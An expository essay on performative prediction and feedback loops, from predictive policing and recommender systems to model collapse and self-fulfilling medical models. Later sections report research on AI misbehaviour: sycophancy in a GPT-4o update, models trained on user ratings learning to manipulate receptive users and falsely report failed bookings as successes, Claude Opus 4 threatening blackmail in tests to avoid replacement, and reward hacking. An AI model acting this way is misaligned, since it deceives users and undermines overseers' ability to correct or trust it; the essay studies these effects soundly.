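With unequal rates, sending no patrols to A is also a stable plan. Officers who never visit A discover nothing there, so the forecast of zero comes true. But if even one patrol in a hundred goes to A, retraining keeps moving more patrols there. A plan is therefore stable in this framework if it confirms its own forecast, even if a small disturbance would upset it.

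The last column adds reports from the public. If residents report crime at the same rate that officers discover it, and the two kinds of record carry equal weight, then G(t) = (t + 1)/3. The slope is 1/3, so the condition holds, and each retraining removes two-thirds of the remaining error.

With equal weights, the slope also stays below 1 when the crime rates differ. For the Oakland rates it is at most 0.36, so retraining converges quickly, but to a plan that sends 59.9 per cent of patrols to the first area instead of the true 56.7. The theorem guarantees that retraining converges to a single plan, but not that the plan is right.

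If reports have a weight above about 24 per cent, the slope of G stays below 1, as the theorem requires, whatever the two crime rates are. Below that weight, the slope may be too steep for the theorem to apply, but the loop does not necessarily run away. With the Oakland rates and a weight of 10 per cent, for example, the steepest slope is 1.01, but retraining still settles at 77.6 per cent.

Ensign and colleagues proposed a correction that reduces the sensitivity to zero. Once the department has corrected for its patrols, A's share of the records is a/(a + b) under every plan that sends some patrols to both districts. The corrected data therefore no longer depend on the model, and a single retraining reaches the true share.

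### Why the lowest measured error is the wrong target

Stable models can be poor, so some researchers aim for optimal ones. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) compares a stable model to a person in an echo chamber, who hears nothing to contradict a belief they might abandon elsewhere. It proposes minimising the performative risk directly, which makes matters worse in the policing example.

With equal crime rates and no reports, the average squared error of plan t on the records it produces is t(1 − t). An even split, which is the correct plan, has an error of 0.25, the highest of any plan. If all patrols go to A, the model predicts that every record will come from A, and every record does, so its error is zero. The performatively optimal plans are therefore the two that send all patrols to a single district. The same two plans are optimal when crime rates differ. With rates of 11 and 10 per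 cent, the correct plan has an error of 0.248 and both extremes have an error of zero.

The problem also arises with accuracy measures other than squared error. In the Los Angeles trial, PredPol's founders measured accuracy by the share of crimes that fell inside the predicted squares. If all crime records came from patrols and patrols went only to those squares, that share would be 100 per cent even if the squares were chosen at random.

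Reports from the public correct this only if there are enough of them. The next table gives the measured error when both districts have equal crime rates.

| Weight of reports | Error of an even split | Error with all patrols in one district | Where retraining ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 0 | Wherever it started |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.09 | Even split |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.33 | Even split |

The two errors switch order when the weight of reports passes one-third. In the middle row, ordinary retraining leads to the correct plan, but a department that looked for the lowest performative risk would leave that plan for a wrong one. The search would also take more work than retraining, because the department would have to try out plans to see what data they produce.

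Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain how this can happen by splitting the performative risk in two. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a possible replacement. Then

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the replacement's error on current data, which a developer lowers by learning to predict better. The bracket is the change in error caused by the change in the data, and lowering it is steering. Suppose crime rates are equal and patrols are split evenly, and the department considers sending all patrols to A. On the current records, the new model's error is 0.5, twice that of the old one. The bracket is −0.5, so the total is zero. The new model predicts the current records worse, and the department's score improves only because the records change to match it.

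The "silent" tests that Mohler and colleagues ran in Los Angeles measure only the first term, so a model can't improve its score by steering. But they don't remove the effect of earlier patrols on the data. If the districts have equal crime and 90 per cent of patrols already go to A, a forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.09 in a silent test, while the correct forecast of 50 per cent scores a worse 0.25.

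Performative power is the best-known measure of how far an organisation can steer. It is the largest average change in people's data that the organisation could cause by changing its algorithm. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that, under certain regularity conditions, performative power limits how much a firm can gain from steering. A firm with none can only adapt to current conditions, much as a small trader must accept the market price. In Plainfield, where officers seem to have ignored nearly all the predictions, PredPol would have had almost none. The software had more influence over patrols in the Los Angeles trial, but its burglary forecasts could still change few burglary records by leading officers to discover burglaries.

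Steering outcomes is sometimes desirable, and *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) criticises forecasts that don't try to do so. It shows that a developer can always find forecasts that stay accurate after people react to them, even if the reaction is abrupt. These forecasts are accurate in the sense that they are multicalibrated, which means the average forecast matches the average outcome within each of many chosen groups and at each level of the forecast. However, they may explain none of the variation in outcomes and may have the highest performative risk of any model.

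To illustrate the second result, suppose a student's chance of finishing school always equals the published forecast. If the school predicts 50 per cent for everyone, half of the students finish and the forecast is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish those who will finish from those who won't. If the school predicts 100 per cent, all the students finish, so the forecast is also perfectly calibrated and has zero error.

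The policing loop with equal crime rates has the same mathematics, because the share of records from A always equals the forecast. Every plan is therefore calibrated, from the even split to the extremes. But here the right plan is the even split, which has the highest error. Steering towards zero error gives a school more graduates but gives a police department a false map of crime. Calibration and measured error don't distinguish the two cases, so someone has to judge separately whether the outcome being steered towards is good.

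One response is to put that judgement into the loss. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) observes that accuracy can be a paradoxical goal when predictions influence outcomes, and that a loss can reward good outcomes instead. A school that wants its students to graduate can count graduations. A police department might choose a loss that rewards lower crime, but if it counts only the crimes its officers discover, the loss is lowest when every patrol goes to the district where officers find the least crime. The department would need a measure that patrols do not affect, such as a victimisation survey.

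### Changed records and changed outcomes

The policing loop formally fits the framework well because a distribution map describes data without specifying why the data change. Most examples in the literature, though, concern predictions that change what happens. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) gives two examples from hospitals. A model that predicts death may lead doctors to replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient then dies. A model that predicts readmission may prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital. In each case, the prediction changes the patient's health as well as the hospital's data.

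When an officer discovers drugs in district A, by contrast, the offence would have taken place without the patrol, which changes only whether the police know about it. Fybish and Susnjak separate such cases using a classification of feedback loops developed by Pagan and colleagues. In an outcome loop, a decision affects the result that later enters the training data, as when a high interest rate causes a default. In a model loop, past decisions determine which cases enter the data at all, as when a bank learns about repayment only from applicants to whom it lent. A sampling loop changes the relative sizes of groups in the data, and some groups may eventually disappear.

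Discovered incidents belong to the second and third types, and deterrence belongs to the first. Real patrols cause all of these at once, and the theorem cannot distinguish them because sensitivity measures only the size of a change in the data. Suppose two districts, A and B, would have equal crime without patrols, and residents report all crime that occurs. Suppose also that patrols reduce crime in each district in proportion to its share of patrols, by up to a quarter if it receives all of them. Then G has a slope of −1/7. If A starts with 60 per cent of patrols, retraining moves its share to 48.6 per cent, then to 50.2, and it settles at an even split. If discoveries instead gave G a slope of +1/7, the loop would have the same sensitivity and converge at the same speed, even though the patrols prevented no crime.

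The difference matters most when choosing a remedy. Fybish and Susnjak describe a debate between researchers who welcome performative effects as a way to improve outcomes and others who want to counteract them. A police department has reason to do both. Deterrence makes the forecast look wrong, but it is the purpose of the patrols, so a correction should not remove it. The correction should instead keep extra discoveries, which make the forecast look right, from influencing the next forecast.

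To treat the two differently, the department must estimate each effect. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) proposes recording every prediction and adding it as an input when modelling the outcome, so that the model learns how predictions affect outcomes. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, this works if, for example, the original predictions were partly random or were limited to a few distinct values. It can fail if they were a smooth, fixed function of the other inputs, because the data then include no cases where similar people received different predictions.

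A square is either on PredPol's patrol list or off it, so researchers could estimate the effect of a prediction by comparing squares just above the cut-off with similar squares just below, provided officers followed the list. With police data, this comparison would measure the combined effect of discovery and deterrence on recorded crime. Separating the two would require knowing which incidents the public reported, or having a count of crime from outside the police.

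### What the urn remembers

In the standard framework, deploying the same model also always produces the same data distribution, regardless of which models were deployed before. In the urn model, however, the next patrol depends on every record still in the urn, and those records depend on all the earlier patrols.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, extend the framework to cases like this by letting the data that follow a deployment depend on both the model and the current state of the population. They give conditions under which two forms of retraining reach an equilibrium, and show that this equilibrium is close to an optimal model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that they assumed the data follow a geometric decay. The 2026 paper allows the data to depend on past models in any way.

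An urn that loses a fixed percentage of its balls each day roughly follows such a pattern if the police database is treated as the state. Suppose new records replace 1 per cent of the database daily, and officers discover crime on 11 per cent of visits to A and 10 per cent of visits to B. If patrols start evenly split, A's outnumber B's by ten to one after about 2,500 days. If the department discarded all its old records at each retraining, reaching that ratio would take about 24 retrainings.

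*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) reports that using data from earlier deployments can improve the convergence of retraining. In the policing loop, including old records changes how fast retraining converges but not which plans are stable, because a mixture of old and new records leaves t unchanged only if G(t) = t, the same condition as with new records alone.

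The urn's memory can also be described without Brown and colleagues' extension. Suppose the urn never loses a ball, it holds T records, and the next record is z, which is 1 for A and 0 for B. A's share then moves from t to

t + (z − t)/(T + 1)

This is stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method where each new data point moves the model by a small step, and the steps shrink as data accumulate. In this description, the memory is in the learning method, and each new record depends only on where the current forecast sends the officer. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a convergence theorem for models that developers redeploy after every such step. The theorem also requires ε < γ/β, so the discovery-only urn falls outside it, just as full retraining does.

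Other parts of policing do need a framework with memory, because the city changes. In Philadelphia, the effect of the marked car seemed to outlast its visits, and emergency calls in American cities stayed low relative to gunfire for months after George Floyd's murder. Brown and colleagues are particularly interested in groups that gain information and resources at different speeds and so respond to a new model at different times. Neighbourhoods may likewise regain trust in the police at different speeds. If a department repeated an old patrol plan in a neighbourhood where people had since stopped calling the police, it would collect different records from the first time.

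## AI systems that produce their own training data

PredPol's forecasts could affect the police database only through officers, who often ignored them. Some newer AI systems have a more direct path from output to training data. A video platform learns from clicks on the videos it recommended. Language models produce text that ends up on web pages, and developers train later models on those pages. Chat assistants collect ratings of their own replies. The table compares these systems with drug patrols, where the policing loop is strongest.

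| | Drug patrols | Recommender system | Generative model | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the system decides | Where officers go | Which items each user sees | What text or images to produce | How to answer a user |
| What enters the data | Offences that officers discover | Clicks and viewing time | Output that people publish or developers save | Users' ratings |
| What stays out | Offences in other places | Reactions to items not shown | Rare material missing from the output | Ratings of other possible replies, and whether the advice was good |
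| Independent data | Reports from the public | Users' own searches, ratings of random items | Original human work | Expert checks, later results |

### Recommender systems

Recommender systems, which choose the videos, songs or products each user sees, come closest to the policing loop. If a platform's model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the platform displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use this as an example of a self-fulfilling prophecy. A video that the platform never shows gets hardly any clicks, just as a square without patrols produces no discovered incidents. If the platform gave each video screen space in proportion to its past clicks, the urn model would apply directly. If 11 per cent of viewers clicked on one video and 10 per cent on another, the first would slowly come to fill the screen.

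Platforms have an advantage over police departments because they log exactly what they showed to whom. They can apply the weighting proposed for patrol data by dividing a video's clicks by the number of times they displayed it. They can then compare videos by click rate instead of total clicks.

This works only for videos that the platform has shown often enough. Suppose 10 per cent of viewers click on the best current video, and 12 per cent would click on a new one. If the platform shows the new video ten times, there is a 28 per cent chance that nobody clicks. The new video then scores zero, and a platform that always shows the highest-scoring video will never find out that the new one was better.

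Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated a loop of this kind in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. Their simulated users had fixed tastes but knew only roughly how much they would enjoy an item before trying it. Retraining the system on choices that its own recommendations had influenced made users' behaviour more alike than their tastes justified, without making them enjoy the items more.

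By contrast, an experiment at Spotify found that personal recommendations narrowed each listener's choices without making listeners more alike. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports the results for two randomly chosen groups. One group got podcast suggestions based on their music listening, and the other got podcasts that were popular with people of similar age and background. The personal suggestions increased podcast streams by 29 per cent. Each listener's choices became about 12 per cent less varied, but the group as a whole streamed a slightly wider range.

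The personalized recommendations also changed what people streamed from parts of the app outside the experiment. Streams that users find for themselves are a platform's closest equivalent to crime reports from the public. If recommendations influence those streams too, the platform cannot treat them as fully independent data, just as police cannot assume that patrols have no effect on who calls.

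There is less evidence that recommendations change people's opinions. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site that resembled YouTube. They gave some participants politically slanted recommendations and others balanced ones, and found little effect on political attitudes. The exposure was short, so slower effects remain possible.

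The two field studies show how users respond to recommendations, but neither followed a recommender through repeated retraining, so they do not show whether those responses build up from one model to the next. The Los Angeles policing trial had the same limitation. Fybish and Susnjak cite research suggesting that feedback loops may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time.

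Random exploration is much more practical on a video platform than in policing. Suppose a platform with a million videos and a billion displays a day fills 1 per cent of those displays at random. Each video then gets ten random displays a day. Measuring a click rate of 10 per cent with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 900 displays, or three months. In the policing example with 1,000 squares, random patrols needed 27 years to produce one discovery per square. Exploration also does less harm on a platform, since an unwanted video wastes a few seconds of the viewer's time, while an unnecessary patrol may end in a search.

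A platform can also learn what its click records leave out by asking users to rate randomly chosen items, much as police can learn about unrecorded crime from a victimisation survey. Yahoo's music service once had 5,400 users each rate ten songs picked at random. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues reported in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2007) that these songs got far more low ratings than songs that users had chosen to rate. But if months of recommendations have altered what people like, even a perfectly random sample measures only the altered taste.

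### Generative models and model collapse

A generative model can lose information even when the loss doesn't come from anyone's choice of where to collect data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained series of models, each on the output of the one before. The rare cases in the original data disappeared, an effect they called model collapse. Their best-known test used OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta. According to ITPro's *What is model collapse and why is it a risk*, the model ended up answering a prompt about historical architecture with text about rabbits.

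Chance alone can cause this. Suppose a phrase appears in one of every 1,000 sentences, and a developer trains the next model on 1,000 sentences generated by the current one. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the phrase. If models reproduce only phrases from their training data, the phrase can then never return. In other runs, the phrase appears two or three times by chance and becomes more common, so its average frequency across runs stays the same. But if the developer keeps replacing the data, the phrase will eventually disappear from nearly every run. The small urn with steady deletion ends up with one colour for the same reason.

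The policing remedies don't work for this kind of loss. An officer who went to an unpatrolled square could still discover a drug offence there, but a lost phrase survives only in the human text that the developer threw away. Weighting can't restore the phrase, because the remaining data contains no examples of it. The developer could explore by prompting the model for more unusual sentences, but these wouldn't show how often people use the phrase.

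Keeping the human text does work. Suppose a developer estimates the average length of a sentence from a batch of human sentences, and call the variance of the error one unit. If each new model learns only from an equally large batch that the last model generated, every generation adds another unit, and the error variance after n generations is n units. If the developer instead keeps all the batches, the newest makes up only 1/n of the total. Its random error then moves the estimate by only 1/n as much, which adds 1/n² units of variance. The total is

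1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow. By the hundredth generation only 1 per cent of the data is human, and the bound still holds.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) proved this bound for linear regression in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They also found that keeping the data prevented collapse in experiments with language models, image models and models of molecules. Their results show that recursive training does not always cause collapse, but they do not refute the original experiments. Shumailov and colleagues had also found only minor degradation when they kept a tenth of the original data.

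Researchers in 2026 mostly agree about what happens when models train only on synthetic data and when real data accumulates. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable in the first case and reports that accumulating real data can mitigate it. Claims about mixtures of real and synthetic data seem to conflict. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1 per cent of real data makes a qualitative difference. According to Gulf News' *How AI cannibalism could affect ChatGPT and other AI tools*, a study in Physical Review Letters found that a single real data point prevented collapse in simple statistical models. *Context Collapse* (2026), however, cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving.

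The sentence-length example shows how all of these can be true. Suppose the developer discards old data and trains each generation on a mixture of new human text, in a fraction f, and text from the previous model. If the model's sentences vary in length as much as human ones do, the error variance settles at 1/(f(2 − f)) times what it would be with human text alone.

| Human share of each generation's data | Long-run error variance, relative to human text alone |
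|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 1.3 |
| 10% | 5.3 |
| 1% | 50 |
| 0% | Grows without limit |

When 1 per cent of the text is human, the error no longer grows without limit, but it is 50 times as large as it would be with the same amount of entirely human text. With one human sentence in each batch of 1,000, it is 500 times as large, about what the developer would get by averaging two human sentences and ignoring the rest. Whether this counts as collapse, or as runaway feedback, depends on how the term is defined. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as a significantly larger error than the same amount of natural data would give, and the 1 per cent mixture meets that definition.

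The 0.1 per cent result concerns the benefit of adding more data. Suppose that synthetic sentences make up 0.1 per cent of the data and are on average one standard deviation too long. They then shift the estimated average length by a thousandth of a standard deviation, no matter how much data the developer collects. Ordinary sampling error falls to that level at a million sentences. Beyond that point, more data with the same mix barely helps, but it doesn't make the model worse.

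A developer who trains on the open web can't easily choose a row of the table. A 2025 study by Ahrefs, a search-marketing software company, classed 2.5 per cent of 900,000 English web pages as purely AI-generated and 71.7 per cent as a mixture of human and AI writing, according to ITPro. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the proposed remedies all depend on developers controlling the loop, knowing which model produced the text or having labels for it. Web archives from before ChatGPT contain a lot of human text but nothing about later events.

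Developers have more control over synthetic data they make themselves. The method in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) generates many candidate questions aimed at the current model's weaknesses and has a strong labeller supply the answers. It keeps all the verified data and trains each new model from the same base model, so errors don't pass directly from one set of weights to the next. Verification adds outside information when it tests answers against an objective result, such as whether a program runs. If the labeller is another language model, its mistakes enter the data too.

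### Assistants that learn from approval

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and its other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

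The episode had the parts of a feedback loop, since users' ratings of one model's replies shaped the replies they would rate next. But OpenAI stopped after one round, so nobody knows whether more rounds would have increased the flattery. The reward was also flawed from the start, because users sometimes prefer agreement to good advice, and a model can learn to agree with them from a single set of ratings.

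Unseen alternatives are less of a problem for AI assistants than for predictive policing. A user normally rates one reply without seeing the others the assistant could have given, but a developer can easily generate several replies to the same question and ask people to compare them. It is much harder to find out whether the advice was good. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to an answer about a business plan may not learn for a year whether the plan was sound.

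Weighting and exploration can give an accurate estimate of user approval, but they can make matters worse because approval is the wrong target. Suppose an assistant gives an honest reply 90 times and a flattering one 10 times, and users approve of 60 per cent of the honest replies and 70 per cent of the flattering ones. The honest style has collected 54 approvals and the flattering style 7, so a system that counted approvals would stay honest. A system that divided approvals by the number of replies in each style would switch to flattery, which has the higher approval rate.

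Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a more extreme version in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models on ratings from simulated users, in settings that included therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users for better ratings. In the booking setting, a model learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Even when only 2 per cent of users were receptive to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

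A company that tracked only its average ratings would probably miss a model that manipulated only the most receptive users. Suppose honest replies win approval from half of all users, while manipulation wins approval from 90 per cent of the receptive 2 per cent and from 10 per cent of the rest. If the model manipulated everyone, its approval would fall to about 12 per cent, and training would soon eliminate the behaviour. Manipulating only the receptive users and replying honestly to the rest would raise approval to 50.8 per cent, a gain of less than one percentage point but enough for training to reinforce the behaviour.

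The users in this study were language models, so it doesn't show how many real people would reward manipulation. Williams and colleagues also found that the usual safeguards can fail. They tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out harmful replies. Each helped in some settings, but in others the models' manipulation became subtler.

Independent data would have to come from people or tests unaffected by the user's wish for a pleasant answer. Experts can grade a sample of replies, and a company can ask users weeks later how the advice worked out. The conversations are also useful because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, deploying a model reveals the whole distribution of resulting data and not just a score. A reviewer who reads the conversations with the most enthusiastic users is far more likely to find the manipulated 2 per cent than one who tracks the average.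 Reviewers should also look for steering, in which users come to expect praise and start marking down honest replies.

### Training text about misbehaving AI

Some researchers suspect that models also learn bad behaviour from what people write about AI. Developers first train a language model to predict huge amounts of text (pretraining), then train it to act as an assistant (post-training). The pretraining text includes science fiction about murderous computers and research on how AI might deceive its makers. If a model takes these as a guide to how an AI assistant acts, warnings about AI could help cause the behaviour they describe.

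*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from the same text with most material about AI filtered out. The third and fourth learned from the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems acted badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's. Each model then answered 4,174 questions that described a dilemma and offered two actions, an aligned one that followed the developers' intentions and a misaligned one. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

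| Training text | Questions that the synthetic documents covered | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, even on questions the documents did not cover. The evidence about bad examples is weaker. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so 45 and 51 per cent could both come from a model with hardly any preference. The added stories also made no difference on the held-out questions. After identical post-training, the model with the bad examples chose fewer misaligned actions than the ordinary one, although bad examples added only near the end of pretraining left a lasting increase. Filtering helped, but it removed about 9 per cent of the pretraining data and nearly everything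 about AI, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of evil machines in fiction.

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI tried the same kind of documents on a larger model, similar to OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. The documents shifted answers to Tice and colleagues' questions in the expected directions, but by less than in the earlier study. After reasoning training, models trained on good examples scored about the same as models trained on bad ones on most tests of realistic conversation, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither. Tests in which the models acted as agents showed no significant difference on average. The researchers call these early negative results. They used only one set of documents and left out safety training to isolate the effect.

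Anthropic reached a more favourable conclusion about its own model, Claude. In tests before its release, Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil" (quoted in Euronews, 2026). Most of Claude's safety training at the time was ordinary chat, and in *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that the model fell back on pretraining when it had to act on its own with software tools. They report that misbehaviour was more common in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about admirable AI and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

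This result is less at odds with OpenAI's than it seems, because blackmail was one of two conversation tests in which OpenAI's models did differ, and the model with good examples behaved better. The two companies also used different documents. Anthropic's described the character Claude should have, while OpenAI's were about AI systems in general.

But good stories can reduce blackmail even if bad stories did not cause it, just as extra patrols can reduce burglary in a place that never lacked patrols. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a 2026 online essay, makes this objection. In the comments, the writer suggests that Claude may have copied human blackmailers from fiction, or that post-training gave it a weak drive for power. Another commenter replies that the experiments at least show that pretraining still affects behaviour after standard post-training. That seems right, but Anthropic's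 public statement went further than its evidence. To test the claim, someone would have to remove the stories about evil AI, keep everything else and see whether the blackmail stopped.

Post-training may also matter more than any of this text. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* (2025), the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the catastrophe scenario *AI 2027*, cites an Anthropic experiment with fake documents. The documents described Claude as a habitual reward hacker, meaning a model that exploits flaws in how its work is scored, and made it cheat more. Even simple post-training that addressed behaviour then removed most of the effect. Kutasov and colleagues likewise got their best results from conversations in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas. A small set of these conversations lowered the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests from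 22 per cent to about 1 per cent.

These experiments all measure how text affects models. In a full feedback loop, models also affect the text, as happens when companies publish accounts of misbehaviour and later models train on them. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used models whose pretraining predated Anthropic's first report on blackmail, so that their pretraining data could not include accounts of the test. Newer models may have trained on such accounts, but none of these studies measured what difference that makes.

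This loop works through imitation, whereas the policing loop arises because police do not see what happens in districts they do not patrol. Weighting the data has no obvious use here, because it is a way to recover a true rate. Each district has a true rate of drug offences whether or not the police find them, but a model that has not yet been trained has no true rate of blackmail for its training text to misrepresent. Developers therefore have to decide how the model should behave and choose the text accordingly.

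## AI systems judged on outcomes they influence

A feedback loop can corrupt the test of a forecast as well as the data behind it. In the earlier example, two districts have equal crime but patrols are split 90–10. The forecast is that district A will have more crime, so the officer spends most of his time there. He discovers every crime that happens in a district while he is there, and residents report nothing.

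| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes that happened | 100 | 100 |
| Days of patrol | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes discovered | 90 | 10 |
| Share of discovered crimes | 90% | 10% |
| Share of all crimes | 50% | 50% |
| Discoveries per day of patrol | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the department scores the forecast by the share of recorded crimes in the predicted district, the forecast gets 90 per cent. A forecast of B would get 10 per cent on the same records, although the two districts have equal crime, because the scores depend entirely on where the officer went. The last row shows the error, but calculating that row requires accurate patrol logs.

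Reports from the public reduce the distortion but do not remove it. If residents report 40 per cent of the crimes the officer misses, the records contain 94 crimes from A and 46 from B, and the forecast scores 67 per cent. The Markup's check of the Plainfield forecasts largely avoided this problem because it covered only predictions that police had not acted on.

### A medical model that does harm and stays accurate

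A medical model can also look accurate because of its own effects. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues describe a hypothetical cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws the treatment from the patients it helps most.

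The table adds invented numbers, with 100 patients in each group. Accuracy is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random survivor than to a random patient who died, counting ties as half. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5.

| | Everyone treated | Treatment guided by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
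| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, but the model looks better than before. The patients it harms are those it had already predicted would die sooner, so the gap in survival between the groups widens.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove two results about when this happens in a simple setting. Patients fall into two groups, and the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one. It now treats only the group whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same.

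- The AUC stays the same or rises if the treatment never lowers the chance of the predicted outcome in either group.
- The model harms a group if doctors withdraw a treatment that helped that group, or start one that hurts it.

Both conditions hold if a hospital that had treated everyone stops giving an effective treatment to the patients with the worst outlook. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was beforehand, so making the model more accurate does not prevent either one.

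A model's AUC can also fall because a treatment works. Suppose 10 per cent of high-risk patients and 5 per cent of low-risk patients would have a heart attack, and a new treatment for the high-risk group lowers its rate to 5 per cent. Both groups now have the same rate, so the model's AUC drops to 0.5. A hospital would be wrong to withdraw the model for poor accuracy. To interpret a change in AUC, the hospital needs to know whom it treated before and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad.

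Calibration gives an earlier warning. The cancer model predicted that 40 per cent of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20 per cent did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, either treatment didn't change or the change made no difference to patients. Retraining removes the warning, because the new model would predict 20 per cent survival for these patients, the centre would still leave them untreated, and 20 per cent would survive. The model would then be performatively stable and perfectly calibrated while continuing to do harm.

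The evidence is mathematical, since the cancer centre is hypothetical and real hospitals have more than two kinds of patient. But the policy is realistic, because doctors already use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid over-treating patients with a poor outlook. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues also found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1.

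### Training that favours changing the inputs

A developer who selects models by their accuracy after deployment could end up choosing one because it changes the outcomes it predicts, though nobody chose the cancer model for that reason. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested which training methods favour such models. They built two small "unit tests", in which a learner can improve its score either by doing the task well or by changing its own future inputs.

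In the first test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other is not random in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, a learner that always predicts zero has an average total squared error of 2. One that always predicts just over 0.5 for the first number has an error of about 1.25, because it makes the second number easy to predict.

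In the second test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Defecting gains it half a point immediately, while cooperating gains it a full point in the next round. The researchers set the learner to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should defect. If it cooperates, training has rewarded it for improving its score in future rounds.

Ordinary training almost always passed both tests, but population-based training often failed, especially with many learners and frequent selection. Population-based training runs many copies of a learner side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In the round before selection, a copy that has been cooperating benefits from its past cooperation and scores 0, while one that has been defecting scores −0.5. Selection therefore keeps the cooperators, even though each learner optimizes only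 for the current round. Q-learning, a standard method without this selection step, also failed in three of five runs because a learner's past and present choices tend to match.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site. Readers became more interested in topics the site showed them, and they visited less often if the top article didn't interest them. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further. The mix of readers also changed faster, and typically only one type of reader remained. Because the researchers had built the readers' reactions into the simulation, it shows only that selection can strengthen an existing effect.

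They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner comes next, so selection is less likely to favour it. This worked in both unit tests, except in some cases with few learners and frequent selection, but it did not work on the news site.

These learners were tiny, and a production system might behave differently. But a company that runs several recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the best click predictions adds a similar selection step by hand. It could keep the recommender that made its users more predictable, even if it trained every version only to predict the next click.

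### Why ordinary scoring stops rewarding honesty

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment or a training reward. It is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Squared error and the logarithmic score that developers use to train language models are both proper. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this guarantee generally fails when the forecast affects the event. The paper calls a forecast honest if it matches the forecaster's belief about what will happen once the forecast is public.

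One example is a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Suppose the chance of a run is 60 per cent when the newspaper publishes a forecast of 60 per cent, and every ten points added to the forecast raise that chance by four points, because worried readers withdraw their money.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 0.250 |
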